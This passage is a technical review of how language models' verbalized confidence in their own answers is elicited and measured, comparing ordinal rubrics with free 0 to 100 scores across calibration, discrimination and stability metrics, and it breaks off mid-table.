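# Ordinal Rubrics and Free Numeric Scores for Eliciting a Model's Self-Assessment

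## Self-ratings, the two formats, and three measures of quality

After a large language model answers a question, a user can ask it how likely the answer is to be correct. The reply is a self-rating, the model's stated judgment of its own answer, which research papers mostly call verbalized confidence. One format is a free numeric score, usually between 0 and 100, where nothing defines the points between the two ends of the range. The other is an ordinal rubric, a short ordered set of levels, each defined in words, from which the model picks one. The choice of format can affect how closely the ratings match whether the answers are correct and how well they single out the wrong ones.

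A self-rating matters when a decision depends on it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list four ways a system can respond to a low score: withhold the answer, check it against another source, pass the question to a stronger model, or hand it to a human expert. A model computes a probability for every piece of text it produces, but many commercial services return only the text, so a self-rating is often the only signal available. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that people adjust their trust to how confident a model sounds, and that automated systems use confidence to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether withholding low-rated answers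 lowers the risk of error among the rest.

Some benchmarks score self-ratings directly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, Scale Labs ranks models by accuracy and also calculates a calibration error from each model's stated confidence. Reporting calibration is unusual. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports of nine model families and found no calibration figures.

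### The same question in two formats

Suppose a model has answered "1869" to the question of when the Suez Canal opened. A prompt for a free numeric score might read:

> How likely is your answer to be correct? Reply with a whole number from 0 (certainly wrong) to 100 (certainly correct).

With a five-level rubric, the same request might read:

> How likely is your answer to be correct? Choose the level that fits best and reply with its number.
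>
> 1. Almost certainly wrong: the answer conflicts with something well established.
> 2. Doubtful: at least one other answer is more plausible.
> 3. Even: one other answer is just as plausible.
> 4. Probable: this is the most plausible answer, but others remain possible.
> 5. Almost certain: the answer is well established and no other is plausible.

The short phrase before each colon is a label, and the text after it is a descriptor, which states more fully what must be true for the level to apply. Some rubrics also include a reference answer, a known correct answer placed beside the one to be rated. Reference answers are common when a model grades other people's work but rare in self-rating, since anyone who has the correct answer has little need to ask the model how likely its own is to be right.

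| Part | Free 0 to 100 score | Five-level rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Number of levels | 101 | 5 |
| Labels | at the two ends only | one for each level |
| Descriptors | none | one for each level |
| Reference answer | none | optional |
| Numerals | 0 to 100, readable as percentages | 1 to 5, letters, or none |
| Order | the order of the numbers | a printed list, from worst to best or the reverse |

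The two prompts differ in nearly every row of the table, so if the second produces better ratings, the cause may be the labels, the descriptors, or simply having 96 fewer numbers to choose from. The comparison can show which prompt works better as a whole, which may be enough for someone who only wants to pick one, but it doesn't show which parts to keep when writing the next.

The study closest to a direct comparison has this problem. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and then rate those same answers in separate calls, once on a ten-label scale and once from 0 to 100. The labels ran from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and each came with a probability range, so the labelled prompt also contained numbers. The numeric prompt attached words to 0, 70 and 100. Even the order of the labels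 was unclear without the numbers. The full list, which *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reproduces, puts "Chances are slight" below "Unlikely", and many readers would have guessed the opposite. The two formats also ordered the answers differently. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, the rank correlation between them (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation) ranged from 0.03 to 0.51.

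An example from medical imaging shows how easy it is to attribute an effect to the wrong part of a prompt. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, asked a model to sort images of bowel tissue into nine types. One prompt asked for a probability for every type, and the other asked for the three likeliest types with their probabilities. Accuracy was 14.8 percentage points lower with the nine-type prompt, which also ended with a sentence forbidding commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer. When a third prompt asked for all nine types without that sentence, accuracy was 18.8 points higher than with the original nine-type prompt. Asking for nine numbers instead of three, which might seem harder, by itself made a difference of about a tenth of a point, with an interval of roughly three points either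 way.

In the same experiment, the prompts asked for the classification and the probabilities together, so the format changed the answers themselves. Kumaran's design avoids this problem because each answer was recorded before the model saw either scale.

Varying one part of the format at a time is cleaner. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses the same instruction throughout, with only the two endpoints described in words, and sets the top of the range to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Any difference in the ratings then comes from the range alone.

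### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. Among all the answers that a well-calibrated model rates at 80, about 80 percent are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst divides ratings by 100, sorts the answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

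$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the number of answers overall. Zero is perfect.

The number of bins can greatly change the ECE. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 of them correct, and rates every correct answer 75 and every wrong one 71. With ten equal bins, both ratings fall between 0.7 and 0.8, average confidence is 0.738, accuracy is 0.70, and the ECE is only 0.038. With fifteen bins, the ratings fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.388. Kumaran used fifteen bins, and a study of ownership described below used ten. A rubric largely removes this choice, since each level is a natural bin.

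The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The score combines calibration with discrimination, as *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) points out, although people often report it as a measure of calibration. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) therefore split it into a calibration error and a credit for telling right answers from wrong ones. The remaining term depends only on overall accuracy.

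### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well the ratings separate correct from incorrect answers, whatever their absolute level. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In plain terms, it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting one half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

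A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Some published definitions, including the one in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, leave out the tie term. Read literally, they would give a score of 0 to a model that rates every answer the same. The omission matters little when ties are rare, but self-ratings tie very often because a rubric has only a few levels and models tend to use a few round values for numeric scores.

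Self-ratings can be perfect on either calibration or discrimination and poor on the other. With 100 answers again, 70 of them correct, there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Ratings | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| 100 if correct, 95 if wrong | 0.285 | 0.271 | 1 |
| 100 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |

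The model in the first row is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for finding mistakes because all 2,100 pairs are ties. The second model rates the correct answer higher in every pair, so a person who checked only the answers rated 95 would catch all 30 errors. But its ECE is poor, because the wrong answers are 30 percent of the total and each is rated 0.95 too high (0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285). The first model also has the better Brier score.

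The third row is the same as the second, except that 95 is replaced with 0. The order of the ratings is the same, so AUROC stays at 1, while the ECE drops from 0.285 to 0. In general, renaming levels or giving them new numbers does not change AUROC as long as the order stays the same and no two levels merge, but it can raise or lower the ECE by a large amount.

Researchers must assign a number to each rubric level, such as "very high", before they can compute its ECE, and they do this in different ways. Kumaran gave each of ten labels the midpoint of its range, so the top label counted as 0.95. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, spread seven labels evenly from 0 to 1, so their top label counted as 1. Had they used midpoints, it would have counted as about 0.93, and a model that picked it for every answer and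 was right 70 percent of the time would have an ECE of 0.23 instead of 0.30. A rubric's reported calibration therefore depends partly on the numbers the analyst chose. Recalibration removes that choice by replacing each rating with the accuracy observed for it on answers already graded.

Which measure matters more depends on the use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful of the two in deployment, because it does not measure whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. That seems right for a user who reads "90 percent sure", but wrong for a clinic where a person reviews the tenth of a model's answers with the lowest confidence, since only the ranking matters there.

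Real data show a milder version of the same split. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Ferrer et al. (2026) had models grade students' answers and state their confidence in the grades. On one dataset, GPT-OSS-120B and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were almost equal in accuracy (79.1 and 78.7 percent) and discrimination (AUROCs of 0.656 and 0.655), but GPT-OSS-120B was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.081 compared with 0.126.

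In Kumaran's comparison, labels gave a lower ECE than the 0 to 100 score in six of the eight combinations, and a higher AUROC in five. For Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard ten-option questions, labels had the better ECE (0.311 against 0.347), but the 0 to 100 score had the better AUROC (0.675 against 0.645).

There are two reasons to read the ECE results cautiously. First, models did not always return a usable rating, so the two formats sometimes cover different answers. The largest gap, 0.087 against 0.318 for Gemma 3, compares 500 labelled ratings with 307 numeric ones. Second, the labelled scale stopped at 0.95. Gemma 4 gave 100 in nearly 99 percent of its numeric ratings on MMLU-Pro. Counting those as 0.95 would have cut its ECE by about 0.05, roughly half the gap between its two formats, without any change in the model's behavior.

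### Stability

Stability is agreement among ratings of the same answer across repeated runs, reworded prompts and different scales. A system that uses a rating threshold to decide which answers to release needs stable ratings, because otherwise the prompt's wording will affect which answers pass. For that reason, *I-CALM* (2026), a study of getting models to abstain when unsure, first checks whether self-ratings hold steady when the prompt is paraphrased or the scale is changed.

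The simplest measure is the share of answers that get the same rating every time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports this share for judges, which are language models that score text, usually text written by another model or a person. On MTBench, a test of chat responses, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment across all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases.

Identical ratings are no guarantee of useful ones. The model that answers 70 to everything repeats itself perfectly. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, accordingly keep two ideas apart. Agreement is the degree to which scores are identical. Reliability is the ability of an instrument to tell the rated items apart, and the usual measure of it is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*,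 write it in its general form as

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance of interest}}{\text{variance of interest} + \text{unwanted variance}}$$

For self-ratings, the variance of interest is the variance between answers, and the unwanted variance comes from the run, the wording or the scale. An ICC near 1 means that nearly all the variance reflects differences between answers, and an ICC below 0.5 means that more than half of it is unwanted. The model that always gives 70 has no variance of either kind, so its ICC is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

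Liljequist and colleagues also distinguish two versions of the ICC, and the difference matters when prompts change. Suppose a model rates its 70 correct answers at 90 and its 30 wrong ones at 60, and a reworded prompt lowers every rating by ten points. No answer keeps its rating, so exact agreement is zero. The consistency ICC, which ignores uniform shifts, is 1. The absolute-agreement ICC, which penalizes the shift, is about 0.79. The new wording would not affect a system that ranks answers, but a system that releases every answer rated 85 or more would go from releasing 70 answers to releasing none.

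The ICC is calculated from numbers, so a rubric's levels need numeric values here too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) applies the absolute-agreement version to judges, with 50 trials per question, and cites a convention under which values below 0.60 are "poor to moderate".

### Rating one's own answer and judging someone else's

Much of the research on rubrics for language models concerns judges, and its results may not carry over to self-ratings because the tasks differ. A judge often has to predict what people think of a summary or a chat reply, and a descriptor can help by spelling out what those people value. A model rating its own answer usually has to predict whether the answer is true. If it has the wrong year for the Suez Canal, it will still have the wrong year when it rates the answer, and better descriptors will not supply the right one.

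Confidence ratings also depend on whether the answer is presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models a question with the same candidate answer, placed either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 18 points when models replied in percentages and by 27 points when they chose among the seven labels. ECE was also worse, by 0.18 with percentages and 0.26 with labels. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with confidence gaps of 11 points for percentages and 22 for labels. Across the six open models, a comparison of labels with percentages would therefore shift by about nine points on average depending on how the answer was presented, although for one of them, Gemma 3 27B, the percentages moved more than the labels.

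The experiment isolates less than it seems to. The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn as the model's answer, so most of the "own" answers were ones the model would not have given. The prompts also differed in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. But a real self-rating prompt normally has both the model's own reply and the word "your", while a judge's prompt has neither.

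In Kumaran's study, each model rated its answer and then chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format, the ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Switching between labels and numbers made no significant difference to this gap. Self-ratings thus seem to carry a good deal of information about whether the model will give its answer or abstain, which has no obvious counterpart when a model rates someone else's text.

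## How models use a free 0 to 100 scale

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or numerals. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks the most likely one or draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model produces confidence numbers the same way. After the word "Confidence:", it might give a probability of 0.5 to 95, 0.3 to 90 and almost nothing to 87. Those probabilities can reflect the model's assessment of its answer, but they also reflect which numbers usually followed such words in its training text, and people write "95 percent sure" far more often than "87 percent sure". *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) gives number frequency, rounding conventions and the way models split numerals into tokens as reasons to test scales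 by experiment.

Stated confidence depends on more than number habits. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined activations, the internal values a model computes as it reads and writes, at the line break right after an answer and before any rating. These activations explained 38 percent of the variance in stated confidence beyond what the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained. So the model already has some information about the answer when it starts to write the number.

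### Clustering on round numbers

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, described round-number clustering early on. They asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to answer questions from eight datasets and state a confidence with each answer. Most ratings were multiples of five between 80 and 100, which reminded the researchers of how people talk about confidence. GPT-4 was an extreme case on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When prompted to reason step by step, it got 93.6 percent of the answers right and rated every answer 100, right or wrong. Its ECE therefore equaled the share of wrong answers, a respectable 0.064, but the ratings could not be used to tell which answers were wrong.

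Newer models cluster too. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), a later version of *Rescaling confidence*, tested six models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 from GSM8K and 817 from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The prompt asked for an answer and then a whole number from 0, "no confidence at all", to 100, "absolute certainty". It specified a whole number because, in pilot runs without that requirement, about 8 percent of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90".

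| Model | Favorite value (share of ratings) | Share of top three values | Distinct values used | Accuracy at favorite value | Overall accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 85% | 81% | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 79% | 76% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 83% | 79% | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 76% | 72% | 0.80 |
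| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 79% | 78% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 71% | 68% | 0.74 |

No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Each model's most common rating was also a weak indicator of correctness, since answers with that rating were right only one to four percentage points more often than the model's answers overall. Dai and Wang describe this rating as a default output, which seems fair.

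The AUROC reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro is inconsistent with the rest of the table. The model rates more than two thirds of its answers 100, and those answers are hardly more accurate than the others. A wrong answer rated 100 can at best tie with a correct one, because no rating is higher. Even if all the model's other ratings were in perfect order, the shares of answers rated 100 and the accuracies that Dai and Wang give for each dataset would cap its average AUROC at about 0.62, but they report 0.79. For Qwen3-30B, which also gives 100 most often, the cap is about 0.69 and the reported value is 0.74. Some of these figures must be wrong. The clustering of ratings is less doubtful, since other studies found it independently, but the reported AUROC range of 0.74 to 0.88 may be too high.

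Clustering also makes ECE sensitive to the choice of bins, as in the earlier example with ten and fifteen bins. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the same ratings gave an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten bins that held equal numbers of answers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which has models turn a number into a phrase and the phrase back into a number, points to a related problem. A model that expresses only a few distinct probabilities will sometimes return a different number from the one it started with, however consistent it is.

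Dai and Wang also looked at the token probabilities behind the ratings. On the 0 to 100 scale, multiples of five held 92.4 percent of the probability on the most likely tokens for Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1 percent for Qwen3-235B. A model with no preference would put about 21 percent there, because 21 of the 101 whole numbers are multiples of five. Even when the software sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, 88.1 percent of GPT-5.2's ratings on MMLU were multiples of five.

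Dai and Wang take the token probabilities as evidence that the clustering comes from number frequencies in the training text rather than from deliberate self-assessment. The probabilities don't establish this, because Dai and Wang did not measure those frequencies, and a model that had carefully arrived at "about 95" would also put its probability on 95. The analysis also covers only one generated token, so it captures the whole number only when 95 is a single token. The paper does not explain what happens when a model writes a 9 and then a 5. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* is more careful in its own experiments, where it treats matching number tokens as an observable outcome that does not show which internal process produced them.

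### Changing the ends of the range

Changing the range is a better test of whether a model picks numbers out of habit. A model that is three-quarters sure should write 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 and 90 on a scale from 60 to 100. Dai and Wang kept the top at 100, raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60, and told the model in each prompt that the lowest number meant no confidence.

They scored the results with an efficiency ratio, which comes from psychological research on how well people judge their own decisions. In plain words, it is the share of a model's available information about its own correctness that its ratings express. A ratio of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a ratio of 0 means that the ratings are uninformative. The calculation starts by rescaling every range to run from 0 to 1 and choosing a high cut-off, either 0.9 or 0.95. Then

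$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad \text{efficiency ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

where $H$ is the share of correct answers rated above the cut-off, $F$ is the same share for incorrect answers, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If 90 percent of correct answers and 60 percent of incorrect ones pass the cut-off, meta-$d'$ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. The denominator, $d'$, stands for the separation between correct and incorrect answers that the model could achieve. Here the method is less clear than the plain definition suggests, because the paper computes $d'$ from the same confidence ratings at another cut-off, "the model's own", and does not give its value.

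Raising the bottom of the scale to 20 made no significant difference. On the 60 to 100 scale, the efficiency ratio fell for all six models, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. Dai and Wang attribute the fall to the models not spreading their ratings over the new range.

By their figures, the middle 90 percent of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points on the standard 0 to 100 scale and about 3 points on the 60 to 100 scale. The ratings would still have covered about 12 points if the model had ignored the new lower limit, and about 5 if it had rescaled them in proportion. GPT-5.2 evidently reacted to the instruction, but it squeezed its ratings together more than the shorter scale required.

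Part of the lost efficiency may come from the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to 90 on the standard scale but to 96 on the 60 to 100 scale, so a rating of 95 counts as high confidence only on the standard scale. This difference alone can change the ratio. AUROC has no cut-off, so comparing it across the two scales would have settled whether the cut-off contributed to the loss, but Dai and Wang report it only for the standard scale.

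They also tried ranges with unfamiliar ends. With 0 to 73, 14 to 86 and 7 to 79, between 68 and 83 percent of ratings were still multiples of five, and the efficiency ratio was 0.06 to 0.10 lower than on the standard scale. In the hardest range, 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, yet those seven received 58 to 68 percent of the ratings. Counting only numbers that were at least 40 or at most 1 as misses, the share of replies outside this range ran from 8.6 percent for GPT-5.2 to 21.2 percent for Qwen3-30B. A model that slipped back into percentages would produce such misses, but some of the trouble may be arithmetic, since a model that is 80 percent sure has to work out that it should write 31.

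Lowering the top of the scale from 100 to 97 reduced the efficiency ratio by only 0.02 for each of the six models. Dai and Wang infer that models favor the number 100 particularly strongly, but the drop was the same for GPT-5.2, whose most frequent value was 95, as for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose most frequent value was 100. The results for the 3 to 38 range are much stronger evidence that models' habits in choosing numbers persist when the instructions make those habits inappropriate.

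### Correctness or commitment

Kumaran compared ratings with the model's later decisions to answer or abstain, so we can examine what the ratings track when they do vary. The table shows AUROCs for both formats on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions converted to multiple choice for the study. The "decision" columns show how well a rating predicted whether the model would give the answer or abstain.

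| Model | Labels: correctness | Labels: decision | Numbers: correctness | Numbers: decision | Token probability: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

For every model and in both formats, the ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness, which matches the study's overall result. Numbers predicted the decision much better than labels for GPT-4o and Qwen 3, but labels predicted it much better for Gemma 4. The last column uses the model's recalibrated probability for the option it chose. This probability identified correct answers better than either kind of rating, so the ratings left out useful information that the probabilities contained.

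A model's rating could predict its decision to answer or abstain better than it predicts correctness simply because the model's estimate of correctness is imperfect. If the model stated that estimate honestly and abstained whenever it fell below some threshold, the rating would predict the decision almost perfectly, but correctness only as well as the estimate allowed. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from each rating the part that the token probability could predict and checked what the remainder still predicted. For GPT-4o's numeric ratings on SimpleQA, the remainder had an AUROC of 0.68 for the decision and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for correctness. Kumaran concludes that ratings reflect a readiness to commit to the answer that is separate from the evidence for it. The separation was less clear in other cases, such as Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, where the remainder of the numeric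 rating still predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59.

This doesn't fully rule out the innocent explanation. If a model misjudges its chances of being right and uses that estimate for both the rating and the decision, the error will be in the remainder, where it will predict the decision but not correctness. Kumaran does not deny that the ratings are a form of confidence, or that they contain some information about correctness. On either account, a high rating is better evidence that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right.

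Activations from Gemma 4 are consistent with this. A simple classifier, trained on activations from right after the answer and before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The information that a simple classifier can read at that point therefore seems to be more about whether a model will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is correct.

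### Right and wrong answers to the same question

The AUROCs so far compare answers to different questions, so a model can do fairly well just by giving lower ratings on hard questions. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the question fixed. They asked five open models with seven to nine billion parameters for a free numeric score on a different range, a probability from 0.0 to 1.0. After the word "Guess:" in the model's reply, they inserted either the dataset's reference answer or another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question, and let the model write only the probability.

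On average, the correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than the wrong one. Of the 12,540 pairs, 46 percent had identical ratings, 32 percent had a higher rating for the correct answer, and 22 percent had a higher rating for the wrong answer. If each tie counts as one half, as in AUROC, the correct answer was rated higher 55 percent of the time.

The models gave much lower confidence to answers that made no sense. Average confidence was 0.183 when Kim and Kang supplied the correct answer to a different question, compared with 0.821 for reference answers. But the small advantage of correct answers over plausible wrong ones depended on how the correct answer was written. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, lists several accepted forms of each answer. Replacing the main form with the first alternative lowered confidence by 0.114 on average, and the plausible wrong answers then scored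 0.019 higher than the correct ones.

These pairs come mostly from hard questions, because a plausible wrong answer was available only where another model had made a mistake. The models were also rating answers they had not written. When the same models rated their own answers, average confidence was 0.913 for correct answers and 0.813 for wrong ones, and the average AUROC was 0.702. The two results cover different sets of answers, so the difference between 0.55 and 0.70 is only suggestive. Still, it is what one would expect if a model could tell which questions it is likely to get wrong but not which of two plausible answers is right.

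A free number therefore gives a coarse ranking of a model's answers, and how coarse depends on the model and the questions. Xiong and colleagues found average AUROCs from 0.51 for GPT-3 to 0.63 for GPT-4, and Kumaran found AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.68 for numeric ratings. Even at the highest reported AUROCs, most answers share two or three ratings, which leaves few places to set a threshold. The difference between 90 and 95 may mean something for a particular model, but that has to be checked against graded answers, and the difference can't be read as five percentage points.

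A model given a 0 to 100 scale uses it much like a short ordinal scale with undefined levels. GPT-5.2's ratings, for example, fall mostly on 90, 95 and 100. Offering fewer numbers may work better. Dai and Wang found higher efficiency ratios with a 0 to 20 scale than with a 0 to 100 scale.

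## The number of levels

Dai and Wang's result for the 0 to 20 scale bears on how many levels a rating scale should have, which survey researchers have argued about since the 1920s. If a scale has too few levels, raters have to give the same rating to things they consider different, and if it has too many, they have to choose partly at random between levels that mean the same to them. The best number depends on which problem is larger.

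### Human raters

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) had 149 people, mostly students, rate a store or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated five aspects of the service, such as promptness, on scales with every number of levels from 2 to 11 and on a scale from 0 to 100. Only the ends of the scales had labels, "very poor" and "very good". One to three weeks later, 129 of the respondents filled in the questionnaire again.

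| Levels | Agreement between sessions | Separation of happy and unhappy customers | Correlation with overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 19.2 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 16.8 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 18.6 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 20.8 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 20.8 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 23.7 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 23.0 | 0.88 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 23.4 | 0.89 |

The second column is the correlation between the ratings from the two sessions. The third column is a t statistic that compares the respondents who were happiest with the service overall (the top third) with those who were least happy (the bottom third). A larger t means the scale separates the two groups more clearly.

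Scales with two, three or four levels did worst on all three measures. Among scales with five or more levels, the differences were small and few were statistically significant. One significant difference was that ratings from 0 to 100 were less repeatable than ratings on scales with eight or nine levels. The 0 to 100 scale separated happy from unhappy customers about as well as any other, perhaps partly because the overall rating that defined the two groups also ran from 0 to 100.

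Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, reached a similar answer by simulating responses to a 30-question survey. They used samples of 50 to 500 simulated respondents and varied the number of levels from two to nine. Reliability and validity improved with more levels, but the gains almost stopped at seven, and the recommended range was four to seven. Simms, who worked on a later study of the same question, doubts that going beyond six levels helps much (University at Buffalo, *Strongly agree*, 2019).

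Dawes (2008), in *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?*, compared ratings from scales of different lengths but did not measure reliability or validity. Three groups of 300, 250 and 185 people answered the same eight questions by telephone, each group on a scale with five, seven or ten levels. After conversion to a score out of ten, the five-level and seven-level scales had the same average, and the ten-level average was 0.3 points lower. The spread and shape of the ratings barely differed. According to MeasuringU's *do people use all response options*, Dawes's respondents used an average of 2.9 levels out of five and 4.0 out of ten.

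Extra levels can still help when most ratings are near the top, as they are in models' self-ratings. MeasuringU reanalyzed a survey in which people rated insurance websites, mostly favorably. The highest level received 58.6 percent of ratings on a five-level scale, 34.1 percent on a seven-level scale, and 29.5 percent on an eleven-level scale. The longer scales therefore showed differences among satisfied customers that the five-level scale did not.

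All of these studies concern opinions, which have no right answer. A person's confidence in their own memory is a closer human parallel to a model's self-rating. In *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship between confidence*, Tekin and Roediger (2017) showed 96 students lists of words. The students then saw a mixture of old and new words, said which ones they had seen before, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each student used one of four scales, which ran from 1 to 4, 1 to 5, 1 to 20 or 1 to 100 and had labels only at the ends.

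Accuracy rose with confidence in much the same way on all four scales. When students recognized a word with the highest confidence, they were right 87 percent of the time with four levels, 93 percent with five, 92 percent with twenty and 94 percent with a hundred. These differences were not statistically significant. One might have expected a 100 to be a clearly better sign of a correct answer than a 4 on the shortest scale, because students gave it much less often. A second experiment, with faces instead of words, had broadly similar results. With only 24 students per scale, neither experiment could have detected a small effect.

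Tekin and Roediger also describe an earlier experiment in which people using a 99-point confidence scale often answered in steps of five, effectively making it a 20-point scale. Models do the same with a 0 to 100 scale.

### Five ranges for self-ratings

Dai and Wang asked models for whole-number confidence ratings on five ranges, which started at 0 and ended at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The wording stayed the same, with labels only at the two ends. They tested the six models from their main experiments and Llama 3 8B, an older and smaller model. Changing the range altered accuracy by less than one percentage point for each of the six main models.

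The table shows efficiency ratios, where 1 means that the ratings lose no information.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Average of all seven | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The 0 to 20 scale had the highest ratio for all seven models, and 0 to 5 had the lowest. The same two scales were best and worst on meta-$d'$, the ratio's numerator, which measures sensitivity. Compared with 0 to 100, the 0 to 20 scale raised the ratio by 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 for the other models. The average ratio was practically the same with the eleven levels of 0 to 10 as with the 101 levels of 0 to 100.

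Dai and Wang then checked whether the advantage of the 0 to 20 scale depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. The gain on MMLU was 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for Llama 4 Maverick at all three temperatures they tested (0, 0.3 and 1). GPT-5.2's gain also stayed at 0.03 when the prompt asked the model to act as a well-calibrated forecaster, and when the lowest number meant certainty and the highest meant no confidence.

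This consistency is too exact to be reassuring. GPT-5.2's gain was also 0.03 on each of the three datasets, and the gains of both Llama 4 models were 0.07 on each. Chance alone should have produced more variation, since the reported interval for GPT-5.2's gain in meta-$d'$, 0.03 to 0.14, implies that its gain in the efficiency ratio on a single dataset should typically vary by two or three hundredths. The regularity has no obvious explanation and, together with the inconsistent AUROCs described earlier, is a reason to want an independent replication.

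### What the cut-off does to the comparison

For the efficiency ratio, Dai and Wang count ratings above a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95 as high confidence. They give only one result for each model and range, without saying which cut-off it belongs to. The cut-offs select different levels on each range:

| Range | Levels in total | Levels from 80% to 100% | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
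| 0–10 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 21 | 5 | 19, 20 | 20 |
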